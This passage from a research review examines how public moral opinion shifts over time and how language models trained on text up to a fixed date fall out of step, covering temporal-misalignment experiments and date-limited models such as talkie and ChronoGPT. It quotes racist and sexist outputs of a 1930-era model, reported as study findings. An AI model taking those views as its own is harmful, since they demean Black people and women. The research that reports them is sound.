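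If everyone in the sample moved the same distance in the same direction, the constant in the equation would absorb the move and φ would not reflect it. This limitation matters for value staleness, and Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), partly addresses it. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 tests. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 per cent of the tests and the updating model in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. A stricter model, which allowed neither lasting individual change nor any movement in the average, still fitted 83 per cent of the cases acceptably.

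Four years may be too short to see people change. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer-running panels and allowed for gradual change in each person's views. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that the data favoured gradual change on 297 of Lersch's 428 questions, but that people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question with an even split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this is at most 3.5 points a decade, and less if people moved in both directions.

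Edelmann and colleagues then measured how much people's views changed. For 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, they separated stable differences between people from changes in each person's answers during the panel. These changes accounted for a median of 9 per cent of the combined variation, and never more than 26 per cent. In the American panels, they accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other people on more than four-fifths of the questions.

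Some researchers think this literature underrates persuasion. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that American moral opinion has moved too fast for generational differences to explain, and that both liberals and conservatives have adopted more liberal views. Panel evidence supports this for gay rights. On most other questions the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a change of 3 points a decade within cohorts is hard to detect in a four-year panel but is half as large as the change from cohort replacement in the worked example.

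### Which moral positions gain ground

To explain why opinion moves in one direction and not the other, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019), in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*, proposed that positions gain ground when people can defend them by appeal to harm and fairness. Nearly everyone finds such arguments relevant, whereas arguments from loyalty, authority or purity mainly persuade conservatives. Under this theory, liberals move first, and conservatives follow as they hear the winning position more often. The researchers compared the theory with over 40 years of American opinion data on 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinion on gay rights moved fast because the case for them rests on fairness and the case against them on authority and purity. Opinion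 moved slowly on euthanasia and banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments about harm or fairness.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, applied the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies. They measured a position's "argument advantage" by asking people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side. The correlation between this advantage and the pace of change was 0.63. The odds of a person finding homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade, enough to raise acceptance from 50 to 66 per cent in ten years. For the median issue, the factor was about 1.2, enough to raise support from 50 to 55 per cent. These are averages over many countries, so swings within any one country largely cancel out. The theory clearly failed on equal rights for immigrants, where support fell even though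 fairness favours acceptance.

The ratings of arguments also call for caution because the researchers collected them after most of the changes had happened, and people may find the winning side's arguments more applicable because it won. The 2022 forecasting study avoided this problem by publishing its predictions before the next GSS data came out. The theory predicted the direction of change correctly on 68 per cent of questions, compared with 60 per cent for extending past trends, but it explained only 13 per cent of the variation in the size of the changes. Dropping 14 questions related to the George Floyd protests or the attack on the US Capitol raised the theory's figures to 76 and 39 per cent, but the researchers chose to drop those questions after seeing the results.

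The years since 2022 are a harder test. In the theory's mathematical version, support among conservatives changes at each step by

d × s × q × (liberal support − conservative support)

where d is the chance of hearing an argument for someone else's view, s the chance that it persuades, and q the share of liberals in the population. While liberals are more supportive, this is always positive, so conservative support can only rise. Yet Republican support for same-sex marriage has fallen by 18 points since 2022 while Democratic support has held steady. Strimling and colleagues allow for events that push opinion off course for a while, and on their view this fall should eventually reverse. The theory gives no date for that, which makes the prediction difficult to test.

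### Reactions to policy and the party in power

Some opinions move back and forth because the question is about direction. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied whether Americans wanted the government to spend more or less. The answer depends on two things:

wish for more = preferred level − current level

Someone who would like defence spending of 100 will ask for more when it is 80 and for less when it is 110, though their preferred amount hasn't changed. Opinion therefore tends to move against policy, as a thermostat calls for less heat once the room is warm. For this to happen, people need only a rough idea of what the government is doing. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka say that television and newspaper coverage is a good enough signal, and that the public as a whole responds to it.

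*The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins et al., 2021) extends the thermostat model of opinion to reactions against whichever party holds power. It sorts issues into three types. On partisan issues, which make up most poll questions, opinion moves against the party in power. On nonpartisan issues, opinion doesn't depend on which party governs. On a small class of issues involving cultural shifts, opinion follows a long-term trend.

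Gallup's immigration question suits the thermostatic model because it asks whether the level should rise or fall. The share of people wanting less immigration peaked in 2024 under a Democratic president and had dropped back by mid-2025 under a Republican one, much as the model predicts. The moral list fits the model less well. The question of whether gambling is acceptable involves no policy level for people to react against. Acceptance of births outside marriage fell most sharply after Republicans took office, which should not have happened if people were simply reacting against the party in power.

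Fast and slow processes can also move opinion on the same question in opposite directions. In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, Davis examined 42 GSS questions from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. He found that people within cohorts became more conservative for a time, which he called weather, while the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones, which he called climate, made opinion more liberal. The overall trend was still more liberal than conservative.

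### A frozen anchor under drift and under swings

Steady drift and repeated swings in opinion affect an old model differently. The table compares a drift of 0.6 points a year with a hypothetical opinion that swings 10 points either side of its average every eight years. It shows each model's error, in points, after its training text ends, assuming the model matched public opinion exactly at that time.

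| Years since text stopped | Steady drift | Swing, stopped at the average | Swing, stopped at a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |

If opinion drifts steadily in one direction, a model's error grows as its training text ages, and only newer information reduces it. If opinion swings back and forth, the error depends less on the text's age than on where opinion stood when the text ended. Real swings, such as the one in American views on immigration, are less regular than this hypothetical one.

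If opinion drifts steadily, a model that weights the last ten years of text equally starts 3 points behind public opinion, because that text is on average five years old when the training data ends. If opinion swings back and forth instead, equal weighting helps, because the highs and lows cancel out and the model ends up near the long-run average.

Acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States seems to show both patterns. In *Sexual morality*, Downey uses GSS data to show that opposition fell by almost 50 points in the 30 years after 1990 and has risen a little since 2020. A model with the views of 1990 would still be far more out of date than one with the views of 2021. We need more years of surveys, preferably with panels that follow the same people, to tell whether the recent rise is a swing or the start of a new trend.

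## Experiments on how models age as language moves on

Before ChatGPT was released, researchers had begun to study how language models perform when the world changes and their training text does not. They trained a model on text from one period and tested it on text from another, a mismatch they call *temporal misalignment*. Nearly all of their experiments measure how well a model predicts words or classifies documents, and few involve moral or political judgement.

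### Predicting later news

The DeepMind study that warned about outdated norms also gave an early demonstration of how models age. Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of models with 287 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one pair for each of two news collections and one collection of scientific abstracts. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's was the same size but included documents from 2018 and 2019. Both models then had to predict 24,000 further documents from those two years.

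They scored the models by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all words)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The outdated model's perplexity was 6.3 per cent higher on the smaller news collection, 7.9 per cent higher on the abstracts and 16 per cent higher on the larger news collection. These differences depend partly on how much recent text the other model had. In the larger news collection, over a third of its training text came from the test years, compared with 6.3 per cent in the smaller one. On all three collections, the outdated model fell further behind as the test documents got later.

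The model did worst on names, numbers and new words. Its perplexity was 110 on 287 words that had become common only after its training text ended, such as "Novichok" and "Ardern", compared with 22 for all words. Its performance declined faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It also did poorly on "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", where changes in vocabulary and in attitudes are hard to tell apart.

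A model 60 per cent larger had a perplexity 5.5 per cent lower but aged at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text predicted better than the larger one trained only on older text. A larger model can learn more from its text, but text from 2017 contains nothing about the Novichok poisonings of 2018. Supplying the missing information helped much more than increasing the model's size. The model's perplexity on a new word was 695 the first time the word appeared in a passage and 76 the next time.

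### Eight tasks in four domains

A model's purpose is rarely just to predict words, so Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021, *Time Waits for No One!*) tested eight practical tasks using tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled examples from one period at a time, with the same number of examples for every period within a task. They scored seven tasks by F1, which is high only when a classifier finds most members of each category and rarely includes items that don't belong. For the eighth, summarizing news, they measured overlap with a human-written summary. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

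To measure ageing, they held the test year t fixed and varied the training year s:

D(s, t) = (score when trained on t − score when trained on s) × sign(s − t)

The last factor makes losses negative for models trained before the test year and positive for models trained after it, so both lie along one rising line. The slope of that line, averaged over test years, is the loss per year. If a classifier scores 80 when trained on data from the test year, 75 when trained on data from a year earlier and 70 when trained on data from two years earlier, it loses 5 points a year.

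Scores fell fastest for guessing a politician's party from a tweet, at 7.7 points a year, followed by guessing which of three outlets had published an article, at 5.5. Summarisation scores fell by 1.4. Scores for identifying how an article framed its subject, and for identifying whether a name in a tweet was a person, place or organisation, each fell by just under 1. Scores for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review fell by only 0.3, since people praise and complain about food in much the same words every year.

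Luu and colleagues also tested whether a model needs new labels or only new unlabelled text. The table gives scores on the latest test period. In the last two columns, GPT-2 was first trained on unlabelled text of the same kind, from either the old period or the test period, and then fine-tuned on old labels.

| Task (old period → test period) | New labels | Old labels | Old labels, old reading | Old labels, new reading |
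|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's party (2015 → 2020) | 78.0 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| News publisher (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 88.2 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| News summaries (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 31.8 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 |
| News framing (2009–10 → 2015–16) | 33.4 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 |
| Names in tweets (2014 → 2019) | 74.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Scientific terms (1980–99 → 2010–16) | 72.5 | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
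| AI conference (2009–11 → 2018–20) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 |
| Restaurant ratings (2013 → 2019) | 58.3 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 |

On the party task, continued pretraining on 2020 tweets recovered 2.4 of the 29.6 points lost. Scores on the scientific terms task rose by almost 10 points, but pretraining on papers from before 2000 helped nearly as much, so the gain came from scientific prose of any date. Continued pretraining on recent text recovered the whole loss only on the task of identifying which of two AI conferences had accepted a paper. Luu and colleagues concluded that, for most tasks, continued pretraining is no substitute for new labels.

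Models also did worse on text older than their training data. A classifier trained on 2020 tweets to predict politicians' party scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, while one trained on 2015 tweets scored 91.4. The researchers excluded politicians who had changed party, so no individual's label differed between years. But each party's politicians wrote differently by 2020, and the mix of people tweeting had changed. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. A classifier trained on the 2015 proportions would therefore guess "Republican" too often on 2020 tweets.

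### Web text and newer models

Recent experiments use far more text and find the same general pattern. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 monthly collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained seven models of 3 billion parameters with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on all the text up to its cutoff. Compared with the model trained up to July 2024, the earlier models had a perplexity about 18 per cent higher on web pages published after their own cutoffs, 11 per cent higher on news and 7 per cent higher on Wikipedia. On the documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, the gap was 22 per cent. The earlier models did about 2 per cent better on answers to mathematics questions, because early web collections held more of the relevant material.

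Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model on each year of three web corpora, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Error grew steadily with the distance between training and test years, and it grew more when the test text came from after the training year than when it came from before. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) found the same asymmetry in classifiers that moderate online comments, and attributed part of it to the sudden arrival of Covid vocabulary. News keeps referring back to old stories, so later text contains much of the earlier vocabulary.

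Some of this measured ageing has nothing to do with how people write. In 2017 the Common Crawl began collecting from many more websites, and the number of sites in the three corpora doubled or tripled. An AI-text detector run by Thomas and colleagues gave flat readings until ChatGPT appeared and sharply rising ones afterwards, but most of the other changes had begun years earlier. The year of a web collection is also the year in which a crawler visited the pages, and many of the pages are much older, as Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?*

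*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable than older ones but often declined faster on tasks about the period after their release. However, whether models do worse on newer material can depend on the task. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were worse at predicting citations for recent scientific papers than for older ones, but better at answering questions about recent news than about older news.

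Whether a model does worse on text from after its training cutoff can depend on how researchers test it. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers from a span of 26 months. The models did no worse on papers from after their cutoffs when they answered questions written by another language model, but they did worse on those papers when they had to fill in words removed from the text.

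### What prediction error shows about values

A change in public values large enough to matter politically would hardly register in perplexity. Suppose a model learned in 2022 that 71 per cent of Americans support same-sex marriage, and the share is now 65. When it reads an article on the subject and reaches the word that reveals the author's side, its average extra error is

0.65 × ln(0.65/0.71) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.29) ≈ 0.008

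Later words add little, because the earlier ones already indicate which side the author is on. Articles in the smaller DeepMind news collection averaged 551 words, and 0.008 spread over 551 words raises perplexity by about 0.0015 per cent. The outdated model's perplexity in that experiment was 6.3 per cent higher, a gap roughly four thousand times as large. Nearly all of such a gap must come from something other than opinion, so a model could have a large gap even if its moral views were current.

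Su and colleagues showed that a prediction can change between models even when the fact being predicted has not. They compared eight models trained on web collections from 2017 to 2024 and measured how much the probability of a fixed question and its correct answer varied between them. One of the more variable items was that a meteoroid becomes a meteorite when it hits the surface of a planet. This remained true throughout the period, but how often web pages discussed it, and in what words, changed.

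A model can also understand a question but give an answer that people have since abandoned. *Asking For An Old Friend* describes a test of eight models, including GPT-4o, on medical questions where new evidence had overturned the accepted answer. The models often gave the old answer because older studies dominated their training text. Answers to moral questions could become outdated in the same way. A model trained on text from before 2022 would know every word in "Is it acceptable to have a baby outside marriage?", but its answer could still be out of date.

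Researchers can also measure moral content directly. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) built separate word embeddings from each decade's text. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. The paper used them to estimate how positive or negative the moral associations of slavery and democracy were over time. For a small set of topics, its estimates roughly matched what people said in surveys. Text therefore carries the moral associations of its period, which perplexity would not measure.

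### Stance and hate-speech classifiers

A classifier that judges opinions or offensiveness can lose accuracy because the words change, the mix of texts changes, or people come to judge the same text differently. Only the last is a change of values. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate language change from task change because they considered it too hard, but some other experiments allow a partial separation.

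In *Opinions are Made to be Changed*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2021) trained classifiers to tell whether a tweet supported or opposed gender equality, and did the same for healthcare. They used hashtags to label tweets from 2014 to 2019, then removed the hashtags. When the test tweets were five years newer than the training tweets, F1 fell by 15 per cent for gender equality and 18 per cent for healthcare. When they kept the old labels and updated only the word embeddings, using unlabelled tweets from the test year, the falls shrank to 5 and 7 per cent, so most of the loss came from changes in vocabulary.

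That seems to contradict the result of the party task, where training on newer text barely helped. Two differences probably explain this. Alkhalifa and colleagues kept the ratio of supporters to opponents the same every year, whereas the ratio of Republican to Democratic tweets in the party task reversed. Their classifier also relied entirely on its embeddings for information about language, so updating them could help it more than newer text could help GPT-2. *TARDIS* (2025) is consistent with the stance result. It shifts a model's internal representation of a text by the average difference between the two periods, without retraining, which raised accuracy by up to 19.2 per cent.

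Hate-speech labels can go out of date because they record what readers find hateful, which can change. Stance labels are more stable because they record what the author of a tweet thought, so a tweet that supported gender equality in 2014 still does. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites several studies in which hate-speech classifiers did sharply worse on text far from their training period. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, while its score on non-hateful posts stayed near 0.74. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings, for example reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

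GPT-4o's score probably fell mostly because hateful posts became rarer in the sample. Its training text ran to October 2023, later than every post in the test, so the fall is not ageing in the usual sense. FLAN-T5-small, another model in the study, apparently labelled every post non-hateful. If so, its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half the sample in 2017 and under a third in 2022. F1 falls when the category being detected becomes rarer, even if the classifier is as good as before. If GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagged the same share of others in both years, its score would still have fallen to about 0.63.

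A second experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of vocabulary. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one word with a recent coinage of the same meaning. GPT-4o judged one sentence hateful and the other not in 9.4 per cent of pairs. The experiment did not test whether replacing the word with a familiar synonym would also have changed some of these judgements.

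### New judgements of old comments

The cleanest way to isolate a change in values is to keep the texts fixed and ask people to judge them again years later. Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling subjectivity*, came closest, comparing ratings of online comments for toxicity from 2017, 2022 and 2023. They measured agreement between two groups of raters as

agreement between the groups / √(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

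so that 1 means raters agree with the other group as well as they agree with their own.

The 2023 raters were closer to the 2017 raters than to the general group from 2022, the opposite of what steady drift in judgements should have produced. The two groups of 2023 raters, all experienced in subjective labelling, scored 0.73 and 0.85 against the 2017 raters but only 0.19 and 0.42 against the general 2022 group. Dutta and colleagues concluded that the choice of raters mattered more than the date of rating. But the 2023 part used ten raters and 50 comments, and the groups differed in training as well as date, so it could easily have missed a modest change in values.

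Individual answers also fluctuate, as they did in the panel surveys. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. A toxicity classifier's accuracy could therefore drop by the same amount because of ordinary inconsistency among the people who labelled the new data. To attribute the drop to changed values, researchers would need similar groups of raters to judge the same comments several times in each period, and to find more disagreement between the periods than within them.

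## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

If old text gives a model old values, a model trained only on old text should answer moral questions much as people did when the text was written. Researchers have built dozens of these *date-limited models*, with training text that ends anywhere from 1875 to 2024. Few of them set out to study values. Economists wanted to test whether news predicts share prices, which requires a model whose training text doesn't include the later prices, and historians wanted a model they could question whose answers weren't shaped by later events.

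### Building a model with a last date

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two families of models. ChronoBERT turns text into numbers for classification and forecasting, and ChronoGPT continues text. The researchers first trained both on 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, news and scientific writing from before 2000, and saved the results as the 1999 versions. They then trained these further on dated text, 65 billion tokens in all, and saved a new version for each year up to 2024. Good dated text was so scarce that they trained the 1999 ChronoBERT on the same corpus more than seventy times over.

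Since each version continues the previous one's training, later versions have been trained on more text as well as newer text. The researchers also began adding Common Crawl web pages in 2013, which noticeably improved prediction. If the 2012 and 2014 versions gave different answers about marriage, the cause could be the date, amount or kind of training text.

The largest model with a much earlier cutoff is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because American copyright still covers most later work. All the text had to be transcribed from paper, and transcription errors are a serious problem. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions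 of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised that to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on present-day web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin does better on standard tests, although removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves its lead.

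Other teams have chosen different dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of those tokens come from Harvard Library's books. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* explains that its developers used these cutoffs because instructions cannot fully remove what a model trained on modern text has learned about how events turned out.

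### Leaks from later text

An old book can contain newer writing, such as a modern editor's introduction, a library stamp or a scanning notice. Catalogue dates can also be wrong. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), a Ranke-4B developer wrote that the team drops documents with doubtful dates and assumes the latest date when several are possible.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how hard it is to keep later text out of a training corpus. Before training small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, Kocur searched the corpus for later material. Thirteen documents turned out to be scans from lending collections that hold modern editions, and filtering by the catalogue's date field had missed all of them. Searching for modern words and years produced false alarms: "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a transcription error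 had turned 1289 into 1989, and a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968. After cleaning the corpus, Kocur estimated that between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of it still dated from after 1918, much of it recent translations of older books.

Developers also test the finished model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of chat models made from ChronoGPT. The researchers gave each version a list of three successive American presidents, with the years they took office, and had it supply the next name. The test covered six elections between 1992 and 2024. Across the 26 yearly versions, the election came after the version's cutoff in 73 cases, and the model named the winner in none of them.

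This evidence is weaker than it looks. The versions named the right president in only 67 of the 83 cases their training text should have covered. Every version from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush instead of Barack Obama, although Obama had been in the news for years by the time their text ended. A model that misses a fact that appeared many times in its training text could easily miss one that leaked in from a few pages.

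Luo and colleagues used a test that does not require the model to recall anything. They collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable each model found a one-line description of each:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose after the cutoff for date-limited models but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from *The New York Times*. But an earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and the released version has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. An average over thousands of events can follow the expected pattern even when some later facts have leaked through.

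Small leaks of later text probably matter less for values than for forecasting. A single leaked page is enough to reveal who won an election, because nothing written earlier contradicts it. But a model trained on one leaked page about married women's jobs is also trained on thousands of older pages that express earlier attitudes.

### Answers on race, women and empire

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a systematic measurement. The researchers tested whether talking to talkie would change people's belief that morals have declined, and it did. Their 240 participants' ratings of people a century ago fell much more after a conversation with talkie than after one with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To prepare the experiment, the researchers rewrote twelve old survey questions as unfinished sentences and had both models complete them. The subjects included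 interracial marriage, married women's paid work, women in high political office, contraception and same-sex relations.

The two models produced opposing views on ten of the twelve. One of talkie's completions described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences work against harmony. Output from talkie also described the death penalty for murder and smacking a misbehaving child as justifiable.

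The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how far the models differ on moral questions in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, some from the survey questions on which American opinion had moved most. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to give a verdict, because in 94 of 300 trial completions it only commented on the question.

Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's majority verdicts with the oldest available polls on eight of the items, and the two agreed on five. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36 per cent of the time. The polls are also an imperfect comparison, because Gallup began only in 1935 and asked some of the questions as late as 1969. Talkie's views differ from a present-day model's, but this comparison gives almost no evidence about how well they match those of the public in 1930.

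Other reports rely on single answers. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It said no, and that the races should be kept separate. In another answer, it described women as intellectually inferior to men. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. Such examples show that a model can produce a view, but not how often it does. Yakura and colleagues sampled each completion 25 times, and talkie gave verdicts on both sides about euthanasia and physical punishment.

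None of their twelve items concerned empire, a subject on which a single answer would be especially misleading. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test question about how much the British politician Thomas Macaulay mattered to the rise of Western education in India. A British government commission credited Macaulay in 1882, but the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had led the way and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A corpus that ends in 1930 can contain both accounts, and a model trained on it may produce either, depending on the wording of the question.

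### Whose past, and which year

Yakura and colleagues warn against treating a date-limited model as a person sampled from its time. Few people in 1930 could publish, and libraries kept only part of what they published. Scanning and transcription then removed more. What remains over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. Developers' choices narrow the record further. The corpus for talkie is almost entirely printed English, which leaves out letters, unpublished diaries, and most of the world's languages. Polay and colleagues object that talkie's developers used what was easy to obtain and have not released the training data, so historians can't check how balanced it is.

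This bias appears in talkie's answers about itself. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen describes asking 70 fresh copies of talkie for their profession, age and home. The speakers in the answers were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

Breen also asked 100 copies what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. This may be partly because Levine and colleagues used etiquette books, one of them from 1859, to teach talkie conversation. Another reason is surely that most of the text in a corpus ending in 1930 is from earlier years. But talkie does not always skew early. When Underwood and colleagues told the tuned model to write as someone from a particular year between 1831 and 1930, its prose read as about 13 years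 too modern on average.

A pre-2022 corpus presents a milder version of the same problem, because the web is much younger than print.

### Present-day views in post-training

No example chats with a computer existed in 1930, so Levine and colleagues had to make their own post-training data. They first turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides from the period into questions and answers. They then had talkie answer new requests and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, to judge which answers followed instructions better. Its average rating of talkie rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had held with another Claude model.

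They concede that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version wrote in lists, like a web article, after the process. Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its opinions, but a judge may still rate an answer as less helpful if it disagrees with the opinion expressed. This influence can't have been overwhelming, given what talkie wrote about Black professors. The tuning also makes the ten-out-of-twelve result harder to interpret, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they questioned as untuned in one place and instruction-tuned in another.

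Present-day attitudes could pass even a strict filter like the one used for ChronoGPT-Instruct. He et al. tuned the model on about 425,000 examples, some of them written by GPT-3. They had GPT-4.1 check each example for any event, product, term or subject that became known or important only after 1999, and kept the example only if GPT-4.1 was fully confident that it contained none. An answer about raising children that reflects attitudes from 2020 but mentions nothing datable could pass this filter, and the presidents test would not detect it either.

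Luo and colleagues came closest to keeping modern influence out of the tuning data. In TypewriterLM's tuning data, every answer had to use only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". But modern models were still involved. Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and a language model selected which answers to keep, so its preferences still affected the data.

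### Asking a modern model to speak for the past

Training a model from scratch is expensive, but prompting a modern one to write as of an earlier date may not be an adequate substitute. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o dated passages from books from 1905 to 1914 and asked for continuations in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen twenty examples. The program's dates for continuations from GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, were close to the real distribution.

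A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on period passages, fooled the dating program but not expert readers. Asked to pick the genuine answer from four responses to the same question, readers chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, and GPT-4o's 10 per cent. Random guessing would have selected each 25 per cent of the time. A different group of experts had struggled in an earlier round, when they had to judge answers one at a time and decide, as the researchers put it, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

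Newer models are much better at imitating writers of the past. *Chronologic* has 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and many ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced. On these writing tasks, GPT-4o scored 26, the tuned talkie 33 and GPT-5.6 72, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. When the researchers deliberately gave another recent model, GPT-5.4, the wrong writer and date for each question, its score fell from 68 to 54, so it was using the social context as well as general period style.

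Recent models' imitations of older writing still read as pastiche. Underwood and colleagues found that the models exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day norms, adding "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and making women too pious. For the study of values, this is worse than occasional anachronism because it would make past and present opinion seem further apart than they are.

*Chronologic* also has a part that measures probabilities instead of writing, and talkie leads in that part. The researchers gave open models a genuine answer and several false ones for each question. Talkie can be compared here with its twin, which has the same design but different training text. The figures are the percentages of questions on which the model assigned the highest probability to a genuine answer.

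| Type of question | talkie, text to 1930 | Twin, modern web text |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap in a passage | 39.5 | 18.2 |
| Writing in a given role | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0 | 34.1 |

The training text clearly changes which statements a model rates as likely, but it is unclear how much of the difference concerns opinions. Many of the answers are long enough that old-fashioned wording alone could favour talkie, and some of the false answers came from modern models, whose style resembles the twin's training text.

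### A model for each century

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied changing values in *ProgressGym*. They continued pretraining the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 separately on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each century. To compare the models' values, they asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, moral principles and worldviews, then condensed each model's answers into 19 numbers.

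One of their tasks for an AI system, called PG-Follow, is close to the problem of value staleness. The system observes the answers of each century's model in turn and has to keep its own values in step. The score adds up, over the centuries,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a is the system's list of 19 numbers and b the list for that century's model. The similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. A system that never updated would score well only in centuries that resembled its starting point. A companion task, PG-Coevolve, lets the system's answers influence the next century's model, much like the feedback loop that makes people distrust recent text.

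*ProgressGym* treats historical changes in values as moral progress, but its task of following those changes would work the same way whatever their direction. Its models are less suited to measuring how far old text preserves old values. The "thirteenth-century" model is based on Llama 3, which was trained on the modern web before it was trained on old text, and it was then tuned on supposedly value-neutral conversations selected with GPT-4. Steps of a century are also far too coarse to measure changes in opinion since 2022.

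### The two-cutoff experiment

To measure value staleness directly, a researcher would train two models that differ only in when their text ends, one in 2021 and the other in 2025, and put the same opinion survey to both. The models would need the same design, the same amount of text and the same mix of sources. Comparing each with the public of both years then gives four alignment scores. These are invented for illustration:

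| | Public of 2021 | Public of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with text to 2021 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Model with text to 2025 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

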